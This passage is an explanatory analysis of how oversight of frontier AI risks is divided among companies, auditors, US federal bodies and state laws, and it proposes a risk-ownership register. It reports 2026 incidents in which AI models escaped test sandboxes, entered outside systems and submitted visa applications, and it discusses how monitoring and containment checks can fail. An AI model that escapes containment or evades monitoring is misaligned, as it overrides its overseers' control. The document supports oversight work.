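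Staff numbers also determine how old the evidence is. Suppose a device regulator oversees 240 certified products and has three AI specialists who can each test 20 products a year. It would test each product once every four years. If developers updated their models twice a year, the average result on file would be two years and four versions out of date. The regulator could use the same staff more effectively by testing products after updates and complaints instead of in turn, but it would have to know about the updates.

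The coverage table for the X-ray software therefore lists only each body's legal powers and duties. A country could complete the table before August 2028 by asking the owner of each risk for the date and result of one test it has completed on a real product. An authority that could not provide these would need more staff, or the country should give the risk to another owner.

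## Assigning frontier AI risks among companies, auditors and the US government

The United States relies less on law to oversee AI than the European Union does. The companies that build *frontier* models, the most capable AI models, have promised to arrange much of this oversight themselves. They made that promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

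The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

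### Four layers and what falls between them

Each company promises four layers of checks. The first two columns of the table follow the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The last column gives a mistake that would be easy to make at each layer.

| Layer | Task | What it might wrongly leave to another layer |
|---|---|---|
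| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems | Threats that no control covers |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the company chose the right controls |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Anything outside its contract |
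| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Whether the reports cover every risk |

The internal team and the external auditor both check only whether a control works as intended, and a control can pass that test and still be inadequate. Suppose a company's monitor scans conversations on the company's own website for people planning cyberattacks, but doesn't scan requests that arrive through other firms' products. The team and the auditor each confirm that the monitor flags what it was designed to flag. The committee receives two clean reports, while a criminal who uses another firm's product goes unnoticed. The team may have thought the engineers had decided which requests mattered, and the auditor may have thought the team had reviewed that decision.

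The internal team and the board committee are both responsible for fixing problems. If the team reports a fault and waits for instructions, while the committee assumes the team is already dealing with it, nobody fixes the fault. The head of the team would be a sensible choice to take responsibility for fixes, since the committee meets only occasionally.

#### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates with the government's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX appears among the companies in place of xAI.

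| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company may therefore sign its auditor's contract a month before it has standards for the auditor to test against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so the committee could easily hold its first review before any audit is finished.

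The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether controls worked, but in the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety". A committee that had read only the December wording might not realise that an auditor can examine a company's controls without testing a model.

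Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, lists other omissions. The accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it reviews, or might agree to a narrow scope that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the criticism is fair.

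The accord also gives auditors no right to see particular records or models. Companies already decide how much access to allow. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

### Government testing and state laws

The federal government can test some models before release, but only if their developers agree. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land. National security agencies can get a 30-day window of early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government cannot approve or block a release. A company's auditor might still leave cyber misuse to these agencies because the agencies know more about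 real attacks. But the agencies would have examined the model before release, not the version in use six months later.

The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, has a broader remit. It adopted its charter in October and has 120 days to consider how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and model control and accountability.

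California and New York have gone further by passing laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk*, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of the following:

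- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The framework must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models and the security of *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. The developer has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any.

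Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a model broke out of a test and entered another company's computers but hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

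| Check | Risks it names | Who answers | Outside check required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack other systems | Each company, without legal penalties | Yes, as a voluntary promise |
| Federal testing | Mainly cyberattacks | Nobody, because taking part is optional | No |
| California's law | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes, loss of control, stolen weights, internal use | The developer | No |
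| New York's law | Much the same as California's | The developer | No |

None of these arrangements assigns each risk to one owner. The state laws come closest, because a developer can face penalties for breaking its own framework. But a developer's security staff and researchers can each assume that the other is watching an unreleased model. The named risks also exclude ordinary harm from products built on a model, such as a wrong diagnosis. The AI Office in Brussels oversees many of the same developers, so American officials might also wrongly assume that it has checked for a risk.

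### Who owned containment in the 2026 incidents?

Testers check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by letting it try inside a closed set of computers, often called a *sandbox*. Several models got out of their sandboxes in 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed that models had reached beyond their tests.

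In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force responded with its first action, telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

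The warning is hard to apply when a test involves two organisations. The model may run on its developer's computers and send commands to a sandbox built by an outside evaluator. The developer can read the commands and switch off the model, while the evaluator controls the sandbox's internet connection. If the developer trusts the evaluator to have closed the connection, and the evaluator trusts the developer to notice suspicious commands, the connection may stay open for weeks.

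No one has established that any of the 2026 incidents happened this way, and those at OpenAI may have a different explanation. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives dismissed internal safety warnings, months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers. If that is right, people inside OpenAI knew of a danger and their superiors did not act on it, much as regulators knew of Washington Mutual's bad loans. Giving someone responsibility for the risk would have helped only if that person also had the power to stop the tests.

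The accord supports making the developer responsible for containment, because each company promises to keep its models from hacking other systems, and independent evaluators have not signed it. The developer is also involved in every test of its model and can switch the model off even when someone else runs the sandbox. However, the developer may have no right to inspect an evaluator's network. An evaluator that builds its own sandbox could therefore accept responsibility in writing for containment during that test, and the developer would remain responsible until it did.

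Before connecting the model, the testers can check the sandbox by running a harmless program inside it that tries to contact an outside computer they control. If the program succeeds, they should not start the test. They would need to repeat the check whenever anyone changed the sandbox, and it would find only the routes that the program tried.

### What an AI audit could cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller audit than the accord requires, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by a model, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, management decisions and use of unreleased models. Testing a model alone can mislead because harm may come from a model the company never releases.

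The proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels*, which show how far a reader can rely on an audit. The first level is the best that auditors do now. They depend heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

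The accord does not specify a level, so a board committee could receive a first-level report on one model and treat it as a second-level report on the company. Printing the level on the front page, beside a list of what the auditor did not examine, would make that mistake less likely.

Brundage and colleagues draw on other industries, where companies routinely show confidential material to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under strict terms. They also want an oversight body for auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from an AI company. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payments from the companies they audit, a change that was part of the reform in Gujarat.

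Brundage and colleagues say that a finding about an AI system could become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. Some auditors are already moving in this direction. For example, Desai describes a commercial scheme that retests AI agents every quarter.

Under the proposal, one party could still assume that another has covered a risk. An individual audit may focus on a few areas, provided that "the ecosystem as a whole" covers everything, but this makes no particular organisation accountable for a missed test. One solution, based on group audits, would be to have a lead auditor sign for the whole and list the parts that nobody examined. Some of the proposal's authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from demand for more audits.

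#### Few audits test how the parts fit together

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed work on *system integration audits*, which examine how an AI model works with other software, users and other AI systems. Such an audit should find faults like the broken link between the hospital's image archive and its X-ray software. Aircraft makers have used these audits since the 1960s to find system-level faults by testing the whole system.

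Davis and colleagues found 58 documents that dealt with integration in AI audits, out of 4,259. Of these 58, 65.5% proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one, and only 29.3% concerned general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Some that claimed to assess a system had measured only the model. For example, an audit of skin cancer diagnosis software reported the model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system.

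65.5% described audits that several kinds of people carry out together. Who led these audits and who was responsible for the outcome was usually left implicit. When one company's product used another company's model, auditors often assessed the two separately and did not test how they worked together.

The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it does not cover the next two years of work. Published papers may also be a poor guide to what commercial auditors do. Even so, a company hiring an auditor now should ask to see a completed integration audit, because much of the literature consists of plans.

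As a partial remedy, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix that sets out each group's responsibilities at every stage of an AI system's life. Assessors then interview people to find out whether they did what the matrix required. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but two small trials are little evidence of how the method would work for a frontier developer.

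### An ownership register for six risks

A frontier developer could extend such a matrix into a register with one owner per risk. The table below is an illustration, and a real company might reasonably choose other owners. The owners are named managers at the developer unless otherwise noted.

| Risk | Owner | Second checker | Evidence | Handover trigger | Default owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
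| **Biological misuse:** the model helps someone make a biological weapon | Head of biological safeguards | Government testers | Expert tests of the version for release, with its safeguards on and off | Another company starts to host the model and run its safeguards | Chief executive |
| **Cyber misuse:** the model helps someone attack computer systems | Head of cyber safeguards | Government testers | Trials on practice networks; share of planted misuse attempts that monitors catch | A partner receives a version with fewer safeguards | Chief executive |
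| **Containment:** a model under test reaches an outside system | Head of model testing | Security firm that did not build the sandbox | Result of the trial program; log of connections | An evaluator accepts a test in its own sandbox | Chief executive |
| **Theft of weights:** someone copies the model without permission | Head of information security | External auditor | Simulated break-in; list of everyone with access | A copy moves to another company's data centre | Chief executive |
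| **Internal use:** a model damages the developer's own systems or evades its monitoring | Head of internal systems | External auditor | List of each model's permissions; random sample of its actions | The tool moves to another department | Chief executive |
| **Products:** software built on the model harms its users | Firm that sells the product | Regulator for that sector | Tests of the finished product with the current model | Another firm takes over the product | Chief executive of the model's developer |

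The chief executive is the default owner because they can move staff and money at once. If the board committee had the job, it would be reviewing its own work. The head of research does not own internal use, because researchers who want quick results have a reason to give a model too many permissions.

Handovers need particular attention when a company shares a powerful model with selected customers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as technology companies and banks, and was adding another 150 organisations. If partners received a version with fewer safeguards, each would have to accept responsibility in writing for its own use of the model, and a list of signatures would show which partners had not done so.

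The register also relies on government testers, who are not required to take part. If they declined, the developer would have to find a different second checker before release. For products, the regulator may have no authority over the product or may not know it exists, and the developer's chief executive would have to find out who was checking it.

### Twenty-four short checks or twelve long ones

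Reviewers have limited time, so a register that requires fewer checks could let them make each check more thorough. If all four of the accord's layers spend 40 hours on each of the six risks, the 24 checks take 960 hours. If only an owner and a second checker examine each risk, each can spend 80 hours per risk in the same total time.

To see which is better, assume that the first 16 hours of any check go on getting access and understanding the system. After that, every 24 hours of testing halves the chance of missing a fault that the checker's method could reveal. Each checker also has blind spots, which are faults it would never find by its method however long it worked. If *b* is the share of faults in a checker's blind spots and *t* is its testing time in hours, the chance that it misses a given fault is

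*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.5^(*t*/24).

A 40-hour check leaves 24 hours for testing, and an 80-hour check leaves 64. The table shows how often all the checkers miss the same fault if their blind spots are unrelated.

| Share of faults in each checker's blind spots | Missed by four 40-hour checks | Missed by two 80-hour checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 31.6% | 33.5% |

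The longer checks do better until blind spots cover about 37% of faults, because they spend less time on preparation. Above that, using a variety of methods matters more than saving preparation time. These numbers depend on invented assumptions, and if preparation took no time, the four short checks would never do worse than the longer ones.

The comparison also overstates how well the four layers work. A board committee mostly reads reports, so its 40 hours should not count as a fourth test. With three tests and 20% blind spots, the share of missed faults rises from 13.0% to 21.6%, twice the share missed by the two long checks. If all the checkers work from the same company documents, their blind spots may be identical. Four short checks would then miss 25% of faults and two long ones 22%, so neither arrangement would work well.

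### Keeping more overlap on catastrophic risks

A risk with one named owner can still have several second checkers, which may be worthwhile for biological misuse.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a fault that would cause $1 billion of damage, the threshold in California's law. Two 80-hour checks with unrelated 20% blind spots would both miss it 10.6% of the time, and four would all miss it 1.1% of the time. The two extra checks would cost $80,000 at $500 an hour and prevent about $950,000 of damage on average. If the fault would cause only $10 million of damage, they would prevent about $9,500 on average, which is less than they cost.

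Even if all four checkers had the same blind spots, the extra pair would prevent about $190,000 of expected damage, as long as the checkers made a real effort. Each should be held responsible for the faults it misses, because otherwise they may all check less carefully, as the paired monitors in Berlin did.

Another reason to treat catastrophes differently is that a developer may get no warning before someone uses its model to make a weapon. A mediocre product, by contrast, draws complaints, and its owner can correct the register after a few of them.

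Adding more checkers is less attractive for the risk of weight theft, because each one with a copy of the model is another place to steal it from. Those checkers should work on the developer's premises, under supervision, and leave without a copy. For biological misuse, the developer could add checks by an outside laboratory, using its own test questions, and by a second team of government experts. Both would record their verdicts before reading the report from the head of biological safeguards, who would still be accountable for the risk.
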